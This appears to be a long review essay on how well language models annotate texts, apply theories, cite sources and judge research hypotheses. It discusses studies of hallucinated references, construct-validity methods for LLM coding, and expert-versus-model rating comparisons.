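In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked about 121 features. On the main set of 115 features, the models' mean F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B tied for the highest score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39.

The best models scored above 0.60 on features that writers normally state outright, such as whether the ritual is a funeral or includes dancing, but below 0.30 on features that readers have to infer, such as psychological discomfort and arousal. Researchers originally collected these data to test the theory of modes of religiosity, which contrasts rare, intense rituals with frequent, calmer ones. Arousal is therefore one of the most important features for testing the theory.

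For the other six features, which concern people moving or vocalising in unison, two people coded each text independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.25 for general movement to 0.92 for singing. The models tended to do worse on features where people agreed less, and Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement roughly limits how well models can do. Six features are few for that conclusion, and kappa and F1 aren't on the same scale. The best model's F1 was also only 0.75 for singing, where people agreed closely, so human disagreement can't explain that shortfall.

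When people made mistakes, they mostly overlooked features that were there. The models more often saw features that weren't, especially in long texts, which offer more chances for a misleading match. Repeating the question helped only a little. The researchers asked four of the models ten times, and when a model's answers agreed almost completely, they were right 81% of the time. About 84% of the features were absent, so a coder who always answered "absent" would have done slightly better. (Two of the four models were small and weak, which lowers the figure.)

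The models used short definitions without worked examples, and a single expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features. Neither this study nor the others above included the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models agree with human coders. Higher agreement still wouldn't show how a model reaches its codes.

### Theory-naive instruments

Psychological tests given to language models show the same gap between consistency and validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks, such as recommending housing. The scores were fairly stable when the wording changed slightly, but they didn't reflect what the models did in the tasks. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a moral foundations questionnaire 1,000 times,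 and the relations between its values differed substantially from those found in 3,902 people. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model 1,000 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like surveying a population.

Pita applies this distinction to coding. In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick described several kinds of evidence for construct validity. One of them, which he called substantive, concerns whether the process that produces a score is the one the theory describes. Pita calls a coding instrument *theory-naive* if its process doesn't use the relations that the theory specifies. A model with a detailed codebook, labelled examples and written reasoning can still be theory-naive.

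In Pita's thought experiment, a boy and a robot find an inscription in a cave about three people who died there. The robot notices the words about death and concludes that the inscription is a warning. But the boy has learned that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead present. The inscription tells the reader to "follow their names to the source", so he reads it as a consecration. Even if the robot had agreed with him about every inscription, its answers wouldn't show whether it had checked how the text positions the reader.

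We can't see how a human expert reaches a code either, and the speed-dating raters evidently used a shortcut, which is a fair reason not to treat human codes as the truth. But this is a weak defence of the model, because a researcher can at least ask the expert for reasons and train coders to look for particular things.

Pita identifies three places where the path from text to code can be hidden:

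- *Definitional opacity*: the model receives only the construct's name, such as "care", and fills in whatever it associates with that name. The remedy is to state the theory's components.
- *Inferential opacity*: the model has the components but doesn't report what in the text supports its judgment on each. The remedy is to tie every judgment to a quoted passage.
- *Compositional opacity*: the judgments and quotations are there, but nobody knows how they produced the final code, or whether a single "no" should veto it. The remedy is to state the rule that combines them.

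A researcher has to work through them in that order, because a component must be specified before there can be evidence for it, and judgments must be made before there can be a rule for combining them.

### Splitting "care" into clauses

Pita's remedy, *grain calibration*, replaces one large question with several small ones. The researcher splits the construct into clauses, which are yes-or-no questions about the text, and the model answers each one with a quotation. A stated rule then turns the answers into a code. The "grain" is how finely the researcher splits the construct. If the split is too coarse, a clause still requires an unstated inference that the model can't make reliably, and if it is too fine, the clauses are about language instead of the construct.

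For care, the *detection* clause asks whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability. The *distinction* clause asks whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, as opposed to mere negative feeling. The *appraisal* clause asks whether the writer takes an evaluative stance toward the suffering. Here are three invented texts:

- **Injury report:** "The patient has a broken collarbone and reports severe pain when she moves her arm. Discharged with a sling."
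- **Complaint:** "They left her in severe pain for nine hours. It was a disgrace."
- **Cinema:** "The council let our old cinema die a slow, painful death. They should be ashamed."

| Clause | Injury report | Complaint | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes: "severe pain" | Yes: "severe pain" | Yes: "painful death" |
| Distinction | Yes: "the patient" | Yes: "her" | No |
| Appraisal | No | Yes: "a disgrace" | Yes: "should be ashamed" |
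| Care? | No | Yes | No |

The injury report mentions a real person's suffering, but the writer only records it. A model that coded the report as care would mistake a word that often accompanies moral concern for moral concern itself. Laying out the clauses shows which requirement is missing. The "yes" on detection for the cinema is debatable because its pain is only a metaphor, but the distinction clause keeps that answer from affecting the code.

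The table requires all three answers to be "yes", which is the simplest rule. Pita proposes fitting a rule to human codes by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each clause a weight. Let *d*, *s* and *a* be 1 if the answer to the detection, distinction and appraisal clause is "yes", and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fitted rule is

*z* = 4*d* + 4*s* + 4*a* − 10

where the probability of care is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The complaint has a *z* of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The injury report and the cinema each have a *z* of −2 and a probability of 0.12. So the rule needs all three clauses, as the theory does. If the fit had instead given *z* = 6*d* − 3, the injury report would get 0.95, because all the weight would be on the mention of suffering. The two rules would agree on most texts in a collection where nearly everyone who mentions suffering also condemns it. They differ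 in their weights, and Pita would have the researcher compare those with the theory, rewrite any clause whose weight looks wrong, and fit the rule again.

Another warning sign is a large gap between the agreement that a single prompt achieves and the agreement that the clauses achieve, because it suggests that the single prompt relies on something outside the theory. A third is that two clauses always get the same answer although the theory treats them as separate. Pita takes this to mean that the researcher split the construct in the wrong place, but the texts could also be the cause, since angry posts about hospitals, for example, may always contain both suffering and blame.

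This is the most developed check of mapping validity among the published proposals discussed here. It tests the theory's requirements one at a time, like the list of conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, but also specifies the evidence for each answer and how to combine the answers. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) make a related recommendation in *Depth and Autonomy*. In their example, a model searches a seventh-century letter about governing Egypt for one element of constitutional thought at a time and supports each finding with verbatim quotations. They also want people to keep control of the difficult judgments. Such care is apparently uncommon. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) mapped 300 examples of qualitative research and found that most automated systems do only shallow work, such as summarising and sorting by theme. They argue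 that applying an outside theory requires stronger justification and explicit limits.

A model may take the same shortcut on individual clauses. Pita calls for clauses that a model can answer from the surface of the text, so a model might answer "yes" to the appraisal clause whenever it detects an emotional word. The quotation makes this easier to catch, since a person can check whether "a disgrace" really expresses a stance toward the suffering, but it doesn't prevent it. A model can also choose an answer first and find a quotation afterwards.

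### The first test

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* came out in June 2026 and contains no new data. It leaves the demonstration, on moral foundations coding, to a later paper. That full English study doesn't seem to have appeared, but in July Pita's *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* tested the method on the authority foundation instead of care and included a few of the English results.

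The July study tested AMALIA, a Portuguese model with nine billion parameters that Portugal built with public money, and two larger open models. The codes depended on four clauses. *D* asks whether the text refers to an authority or the social order. *A*₁ asks whether it takes a stance on obedience or order, *A*₂ whether it judges a power-holder's conduct or fitness, and *A*₃ whether it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values. Three more clauses asked about neighbouring moral foundations, but only to help diagnose errors. The rule was

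(*D* and (*A*₁ or *A*₂)) or *A*₃

The rule codes "The president has disgraced his office" as authority because it satisfies both *D* and *A*₂, but not "The president spoke in Ohio", which satisfies only *D*. The rule has no fitted weights, which is an improvement in one respect, because it can't be tuned to match the human codes.

Each model coded 748 Reddit comments in Portuguese translation, once with the whole codebook in a single prompt and once clause by clause. Pita calls the difference between the two F1 scores the recovery gap. A gap below 0.05 counts as closed, and one of 0.10 or more as open.

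| Model | Language of instructions | F1, single prompt | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA-9B | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA-9B | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA scores nearly as high on agreement as models eight to thirteen times its size, but its clause answers reproduce only about half of that score. The gap was just as wide on the 448 comments that Pita had held back for the main test, at 0.358 (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434).

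Pita infers that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory. This doesn't quite follow, because a wide gap can also mean that a model answers the separate questions badly. AMALIA answered "yes" to *D* for only 18% of the comments, although human coders had marked half of them as authority and the clause covers police, parents, God and laws. A model that misses this many plain references may lean toward "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models' yes-or-no verdicts depend partly on the answer word and its position, and that the size of this effect varies between models. That study concerned models' own moral judgments, but the clauses also require yes-or-no answers.

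Some separate evidence suggests that AMALIA took shortcuts. Using a single prompt, it coded 46 comments as authority when the human coders had unanimously rejected that code. Claude Fable 5, acting as a panel of readers, attributed 36 of these errors to surface features or to no identifiable signal. The most common cause was moral outrage about something else. These were all mistakes, so they can't show how AMALIA reached its correct codes. The panel also judged that in more than half of the errors it read, the passages AMALIA quoted as evidence were at best partly grounded in the text, which is a problem for a method that relies on quotations.

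A small gap can also mislead, because two methods can score the same while finding different cases. Suppose there are 100 real cases, and each method finds 75 of them and adds 25 false ones. Both methods have an F1 of 0.75, so the gap is zero, yet they might have only 50 correct cases in common. Pita accepts that a closed gap doesn't prove that the single prompt follows the theory. It shows only that the model can code the construct through its parts. That may be enough for a researcher. If GPT-OSS-120B codes nearly as well clause by clause as it does with the single prompt, the researcher can use the clause-by-clause codes, which come with reasons that can be checked, without knowing how the single prompt works.

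The result for GPT-OSS is encouraging but narrow. Pita had refined the clauses over seven rounds against the English corpus, and the Portuguese comments are translations from that corpus, so new texts would be a harder test. The standard is also uncertain, since the human coders were unanimous about only 57 of the 374 comments that counted as authority. But the study cost about €30 and took about 90 minutes of human reading, so other researchers could easily repeat it with other constructs.

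### Where the method doesn't apply

Grain calibration needs a theory that specifies its parts before coding starts, so it doesn't suit grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop their categories from the texts as they read. Many theories have a recognisable core but no agreed list of conditions. For those, the researcher has to write the list, and two researchers might write different ones.

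The method can't show that the theory is true. If people don't have a distinct moral concern for authority, a well-calibrated instrument will consistently measure the wrong thing, as Pita acknowledges. The method also tests only the theory the researcher has chosen. The clauses for care can show that an injury report doesn't express care, but not whether moral foundations theory was a useful way to read medical records.

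## Theory and citation in published academic writing

Published scholarship can show what gets into print, but it's poor evidence of what caused it, because readers usually don't know how much of an article a model wrote or why the author picked the theory. Researchers who run a test, by contrast, choose the cases and know which answers came from a model.

### Circling a claim

In "LLMs are metaphor machines", a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, the digital culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg criticises a published article that she infers a language model wrote. She describes two faults. *Orbital argumentation* is prose that circles a topic without reaching a claim, and a *misaligned citation* names the right author but the wrong work.

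Rettberg took the first term from the writing scholar John Gallagher, who explains it in *The orbital argumentation of AI writing*, on the blog meresophistry. Gallagher is picturing something that gravity holds near an object without the two ever touching. He complains that AI-written summaries mention "insights" without stating them. The prose seems fine when skimmed, but a careful reader notices that the sentences don't connect.

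An orbital answer to the manager with the two departments might be: "Game theory offers valuable insights into the interplay of trust and incentives between departments." This names a real theory and isn't false, but it doesn't identify a game, so there is nothing to compare with the payoffs. In Toulmin's terms, orbital argumentation lacks a claim, while out-of-context hallucination makes a claim without a warrant. The prisoner's dilemma answer is more dangerous because a manager can act on it, but it's easier to refute.

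Gallagher supports his view with two maps that GPT-5 drew for him in August 2025. One showed Illinois as a rectangle, with its cities at roughly the right latitudes and longitudes. The other showed the US states with fairly good outlines but absurd labels. He thinks people notice such faults at once in a picture but miss similar ones in prose. That may be true, but the maps are weak evidence for it because drawing a map and connecting sentences are very different tasks.

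Misaligned citations are easier to identify. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling explained focal points, the solutions people converge on without communicating, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose an article credits the idea to his 1971 paper on segregated neighbourhoods. The author, the idea and the paper are all real, but the paper doesn't explain focal points. A misaligned citation like this suggests that nobody opened the cited work, but it doesn't prove that anyone misapplied the theory, because the idea may still fit the case.

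Association could explain these citations. An author's name often appears near the author's main topics, so a model can connect the two without tracking which claim appears in which work. The same kind of recombination is easier to see in references to works that don't exist. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of a recurring example, "Education Governance and Datafication", which is attributed to two real researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. The study found that models build such references from real authors, journals, dates and keywords, in predictable ways.

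Rettberg's phrase "metaphor machines" also suits misapplied theory, since one striking resemblance can be enough for a metaphor but not for a theory.

Her evidence can't show that a model wrote the article, because a careless person could produce both faults. Gallagher makes the same point about orbital argumentation, recalling a college friend, Graham, who wrote about books he hadn't read by stitching passages together with vague claims, and who usually got a good grade. Banting (2025), in *Simulated Social Action*, avoided this problem by prompting ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to write research articles of literary criticism, then comparing them with the discipline's usual patterns of argument. However, articles that chatbots produce for a study may differ from those scholars choose to publish.

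Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, argues that a model's involvement reveals very little about whether research is good. Bresnahan would rather know whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and whether the authors understand the work and accept responsibility for it. By that standard, an argument that never reaches a claim fails whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Counting invented references

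Invented references are easier to study because a work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Their program took the title from each reference, searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others weren't academic works, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model filtered out the non-academic works and cleaned up the bad titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then looked for those titles on Google Scholar.

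An unmatched title may belong to a real work in an obscure journal, so Zhao and colleagues didn't label any single reference as invented. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022, and they attributed only the later rise above that level to language models. If 1% of titles were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, they would estimate that 0.4% are invented. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

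| Collection | Papers checked | References checked | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

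The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that supply citations automatically. On arXiv, the excess was larger in subfields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, with a correlation of 0.44.

Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like authors accepting some of a model's suggestions without checking them than like a few people uploading many wholly fabricated papers.

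The rise is convincing, but the total is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues call it conservative, but they assumed that the trends up to August continued until December. PubMed Central also supplies nearly two thirds of the August count. A share of 0.27% would be only about 800 references a month in the 10% sample, so they must have multiplied the result by about ten.

Another count of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found a much lower rate of invented references. Its lead researcher, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, discusses it in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026). His team screened about 2.5 million papers and found that invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a share of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 invented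 references per 10,000 papers. This is more than twenty times Topaz's 2026 figure, although it is for an earlier date.

The two teams counted differently. Topaz says the hardest part was separating fabrications from honest mistakes and shortened titles, so his team may have missed some fabrications while avoiding false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' excess may include other kinds of unmatched references that became more common after 2022. If Topaz's figure for PubMed Central is more accurate, Zhao and colleagues' annual total would fall by more than half. Both counts still rise steeply, and neither depends on opinions about which articles sound like AI.

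Topaz began the work after a chatbot added an invented reference while polishing one of his commentaries. He studies AI and had checked the references himself, but he didn't notice the invented one until a journal editor questioned it.

### Real works cited for the wrong claims

Neither count covers the citations most relevant to misapplied theory. Zhao and colleagues' program compares titles, so Schelling's paper on segregation would pass even if an article cited it for focal points. A game theory textbook would also pass if an article cited it to support calling the data-sharing case a prisoner's dilemma. Checking whether a work supports a sentence requires reading both.

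Zhao and colleagues didn't count real citations attached to claims that the sources don't make, though they describe these as more common than invented citations and harder to detect. They probably missed some invented citations too, because their program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title that is often cited, such as "Education Governance and Datafication", could therefore count as real.

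Software can prevent invented references without preventing real sources from being cited for claims they don't support. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* outlines a system where the model retrieves documents and writes only an identifier for the one it is citing. An ordinary program checks that the identifier exists and replaces it with the full reference. In Tay's example, a document says that Singapore's first public branch library was in Queenstown. The model could still write that Queenstown has the country's *largest* library and attach the same identifier, and the program would accept it.

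Spinellis is sceptical of such tools in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*. He compares heaping references onto a paper, whether or not they are correct, to a cargo cult, whose members build imitation control towers in the hope that planes will come. In this comparison, correcting the references' details is like carving better wooden headphones. The comparison goes too far, because a reader can open a source that exists and find that it doesn't support the claim.

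Journals don't reliably catch even non-existent references, which are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Misapplied theory isn't necessarily harder for reviewers to catch, because a reviewer who never looks up titles may still know enough game theory to see that a stag hunt isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

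The references also hint at which theories models are likely to favour. When an invented reference named an identifiable researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to name prominent authors. Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently favour highly cited papers when they generate references. These findings fit McBride's argument that models favour what is common. However, neither study tested which theories models choose, and a famous work is often the right one to cite.

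### Ornamental theory before language models

People also cite theories they don't use. Isabella and Mesquita (2026), in *Theory*, argue that management researchers increasingly treat theory as ornament. They say articles still present a theoretical framework, but often only to satisfy journals, while findings accumulate with little connection to it. They worry that AI will make this worse by making text easy to recombine, but they also blame the pressure to publish and the growth of empirical methods. Their essay doesn't measure how common the practice is or how much of it is due to AI.

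One of their remedies is to accept studies that don't yet have a theory, which resembles giving a model credit for answering "I don't know". If a journal requires a theory in every article, an author whose findings fit none has a reason to name one anyway. Donald Hambrick argued similarly in 2007 that the leading management journals' insistence on theory had become too much of a good thing.

In their 1995 article "What theory is not", Robert Sutton and Barry Staw listed five things that authors pass off as theory, starting with references. They argued that an author who cites an earlier theory must still set out the causal argument taken from it and connect that argument to the new study.

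In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article about quantum gravity in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, then revealed that he had written it as a parody full of nonsense. He and Jean Bricmont, also a physicist, followed it with a book about well-known thinkers who misused mathematics and physics, published in English as *Intellectual Impostures* and *Fashionable Nonsense*. One of the abuses they describe is importing concepts from the natural sciences into the humanities or social sciences without any justification, which closely resembles out-of-context hallucination in language models.

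One of Sokal and Bricmont's examples is the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who told an American audience that a torus, the surface of a doughnut, is exactly the structure of the neurotic. When asked whether this was only an analogy, he said it wasn't. If he meant it literally, he needed to explain how the two correspond, including, for instance, what in a neurotic person corresponds to the hole. Sokal and Bricmont object that he gave no argument for the connection.

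Critics of Sokal and Bricmont replied that the two had read metaphors too literally and had picked out the worst passages. Sokal and Bricmont answered the first point by arguing that a metaphor normally explains something unfamiliar through something familiar, and few readers of psychoanalysis are familiar with topology. Gentner describes analogy in a similar way. The second point is stronger. The passages show that eminent scholars can misuse theories, but a collection of bad passages can't show how often they do.

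*On citations, AI, and 'not reading'* (2025) argues that scholars who don't check footnotes and authors who don't read what they cite share the blame with language models.

So people make this error too. Models may even have learned it from them, since the training data include articles that use theory as decoration. Two things could still be new: a model can produce the error with almost no effort, and it usually describes the theory well. The writers whom Sokal and Bricmont attacked often got the science wrong, which is how the two physicists caught them. A correct and fluent account of a theory used to be some evidence that the author had studied it, but it's now much weaker evidence.

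Zhao and colleagues' design suggests how to test whether the error has become more common. Experts could read a random sample of management articles from before and after late 2022, without knowing the dates, and judge whether each gives a reason for applying its theory to its case. The earlier articles would give the human baseline, and only errors above that rate could be due to models. The researchers would still have to check whether the increase was larger in articles with more signs of AI use. Without the baseline, a badly argued article from 2026 is weak evidence about models, even if a model wrote it.

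### Using models to build theory

Some organisation scholars expect language models to improve theoretical work. Joep Cornelissen and colleagues discussed the possibilities in a 2024 editorial in *Organization Theory*. The same year, Matteo Tranchero and colleagues proposed in "Theorizing with Large Language Models" that researchers run exploratory experiments on people simulated by language models.

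In the data-sharing case, for example, a researcher could have models play the two department heads, raise the lone withholder's payoff from 3 to 5, and see whether sharing collapses. The researcher could then change the players' goals or information and prompt the models to explain their choices. Tranchero and colleagues applied the method to a theory about how people explore under uncertainty. They report that it reproduced the results of experiments with human subjects at a much lower cost and helped clarify when the theory holds.

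Researchers misapply a theory when they ignore its boundary conditions, so a model that helps them find those conditions makes the theory harder to misuse. This is a real counterargument. Researchers also don't have to rely on the model being right, because they can treat its result as a hypothesis and test it on people.

A simulated manager may behave as textbooks say people behave. Models are trained on a great deal of game theory, and matching a published experiment proves little if the results were in the training data. GPT-3.5's answers to Abdurahman and colleagues' moral questionnaire also suggest that simulated people differ from real ones. A better test would use experiments with unpublished human results. The players' explanations need similar caution, since a model can produce a plausible reason for a choice that had other causes.

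A simulation is a closed domain in Collins's sense, because the researcher has fixed the players and their options. Collins's objection would apply to the next step, deciding whether a real organisation resembles the simulated one. Researchers can use Tranchero and colleagues' method to get ideas about what to look for, but not to make that comparison.

Since 2024, the evidence has most favoured the optimists where answers can be checked. GPT-6 Astra adapted a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which shows that a model can recognise what must change when a theory is applied to a new case. Models do worst in fields with many competing theories, according to scientists' ratings in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026). The same study analyses 39 million papers and finds that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's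 release. The timing doesn't prove that models caused the decline. If they did, they may be making it harder to learn where theories stop working, because that depends on researchers reporting when an expected effect didn't appear.

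## Expert ratings and expert review

An expert can check whether a model has misapplied a theory. Experts are better than other readers at noticing irrelevant science in an explanation, but they often disagree with one another, and their time is expensive. Another model could do the reviewing instead, and several research groups have measured how closely models' judgments match those of experts.

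### Why non-experts are persuaded

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes the design. Participants read about a psychological phenomenon, such as the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets when it appears very soon after the first. They then read an explanation and rated how satisfying they found it. The explanation was either good or bad, and either included neuroscience or didn't. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones only repeated the result in other words. Here are invented examples of the four versions:

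| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Processing the first target takes up attention for a moment, which leaves little for the second. | Scans show activity in the brain's visual areas. Processing the first target takes up attention for a moment, which leaves little for the second. |
| **Bad** | People miss the second target because it's hard to notice one that comes right after another. | Scans show activity in the brain's visual areas. People miss the second target because it's hard to notice one that comes right after another. |

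Including neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices in the first experiment but made no difference to the good ones. Students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course showed the same pattern. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* reports that only people with a degree in cognitive neuroscience or a related area, or studying for one, could identify the nonsense.

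*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that the added neuroscience mostly restated the description in other terms. It also cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, and ones that add an empty label for the phenomenon. But length doesn't seem to explain the neuroscience effect, since a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that the effect depended on neither length nor jargon. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, experts judged that the added neuroscience made even the good explanations worse, while the participants preferred explanations that included it.

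McCabe and Castel reported a related effect, that pictures of brains make scientific claims more persuasive, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate their finding. These failures are a reason to doubt the effect of pictures, but they aren't direct evidence against the effect of written explanations.

These experiments didn't involve language models or named theories, so they are only indirect evidence about misapplied theory. But a theory's name can also be an empty label. To a manager who doesn't know the theory, "The departments withhold their data because they're in a prisoner's dilemma" means little more than that the departments don't cooperate because they're in a situation where people don't cooperate. The result for the students is the most worrying because it suggests a little training may not protect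 a reader. Someone who has taken one course in game theory may recognise the prisoner's dilemma, remember that it concerns failures to cooperate, and never look at the payoffs.

### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (earlier titled *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*), asked for ratings from people who knew their cases very well. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal. About 88% were in biology or medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. From each paper, a model extracted the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses, given only the puzzle and the background.

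The researchers invited the papers' authors to rate five of these hypotheses on scales from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue the idea. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Hypotheses in social science received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, but the differences between fields were small, and average ratings in every field were near the middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle in social science because it has many competing theories, some of which change as people respond to how they are categorized. They found no support for two other explanations. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because a sample of training data covered the vocabulary of the social science papers better than that of the biology and chemistry papers.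 Social scientists also did not rate the ideas as probable, as they should have if the models had merely proposed obvious ones.

Competing theories are a plausible explanation, but social scientists may also rate more harshly. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that a score means the same thing in every field. The ratings therefore don't establish that models handle theories worse in social science.

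Experts also rate the ideas, not whether the theory behind them fits. Suppose a model proposes that fining the two departments for withholding data will make them share more, because they're in a prisoner's dilemma. If they're actually in a stag hunt, the theory is wrong, but a large enough fine would still work. An expert could therefore reasonably rate the hypothesis as feasible and probable, and an experiment could confirm it.

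The study's finding about null hypotheses is closer to the question. A null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent, as in "A has no effect on B". The authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of their papers, but every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Saying that a theory doesn't apply to a case is a similar kind of negative claim, so a model that rarely proposes null hypotheses may also rarely say that a theory doesn't apply. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because some authors had seen preliminary results that weren't available to the models.

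The scientists also knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoided this problem with blinded expert review. It compared proposals that AI agents wrote from the literature available through 2025 with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Published papers have an advantage, since many weak ideas never become papers. But the pattern fits the complaint that models' prose is better than their reasoning, and it means that good presentation is a poor guide to whether a proposal will work.

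### Automated judges

Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and scales as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, while the models rated almost everything somewhat above the middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely changed this.

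The models also rated ideas from other models higher than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1's average novelty ratings were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors' hypotheses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether this gap was justified, but nothing in them supports such a large one.

Training helped. Bao and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model learns a score *r* for each hypothesis, and the probability that a scientist prefers A to B is

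1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

For example, if A scores 1 point higher than B, the scientist should prefer A about 73% of the time. The table shows the share of new pairs that each judge ranked the same way as the scientist, where guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
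| Best existing model trained on general human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |

These results beat the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found between independent reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions. It would be easy to conclude that the trained models judge better than experts, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one of two papers really is better, and each reviewer has an independent probability *q* of preferring it. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

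*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.61

which gives a *q* of about 0.73. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a reviewer 73% of the time, and 61% isn't a ceiling. The tasks also differ, since the reviewers were judging whole papers by other people, while the scientists were judging short hypotheses about their own work.

Models trained only on novelty got 41% to 49% of the feasibility comparisons right, no better than guessing. A judge trained to predict novelty is therefore unlikely to be good at spotting misapplied theory. Developers would probably need to train a judge for that on experts' assessments of how theories are used.

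Soundness is closer to the question of whether a theory fits. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models tried to match experts' judgments of whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B caught only 5.4% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound, but accepted all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 52.7% to 65.0%, when guessing would give 50%. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and its scores don't show how well current ones would do.

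### Researchers and models on the same proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested much newer models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

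To see how reliable the scores were, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they agreed about which of two proposals answering the same question was better.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
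| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

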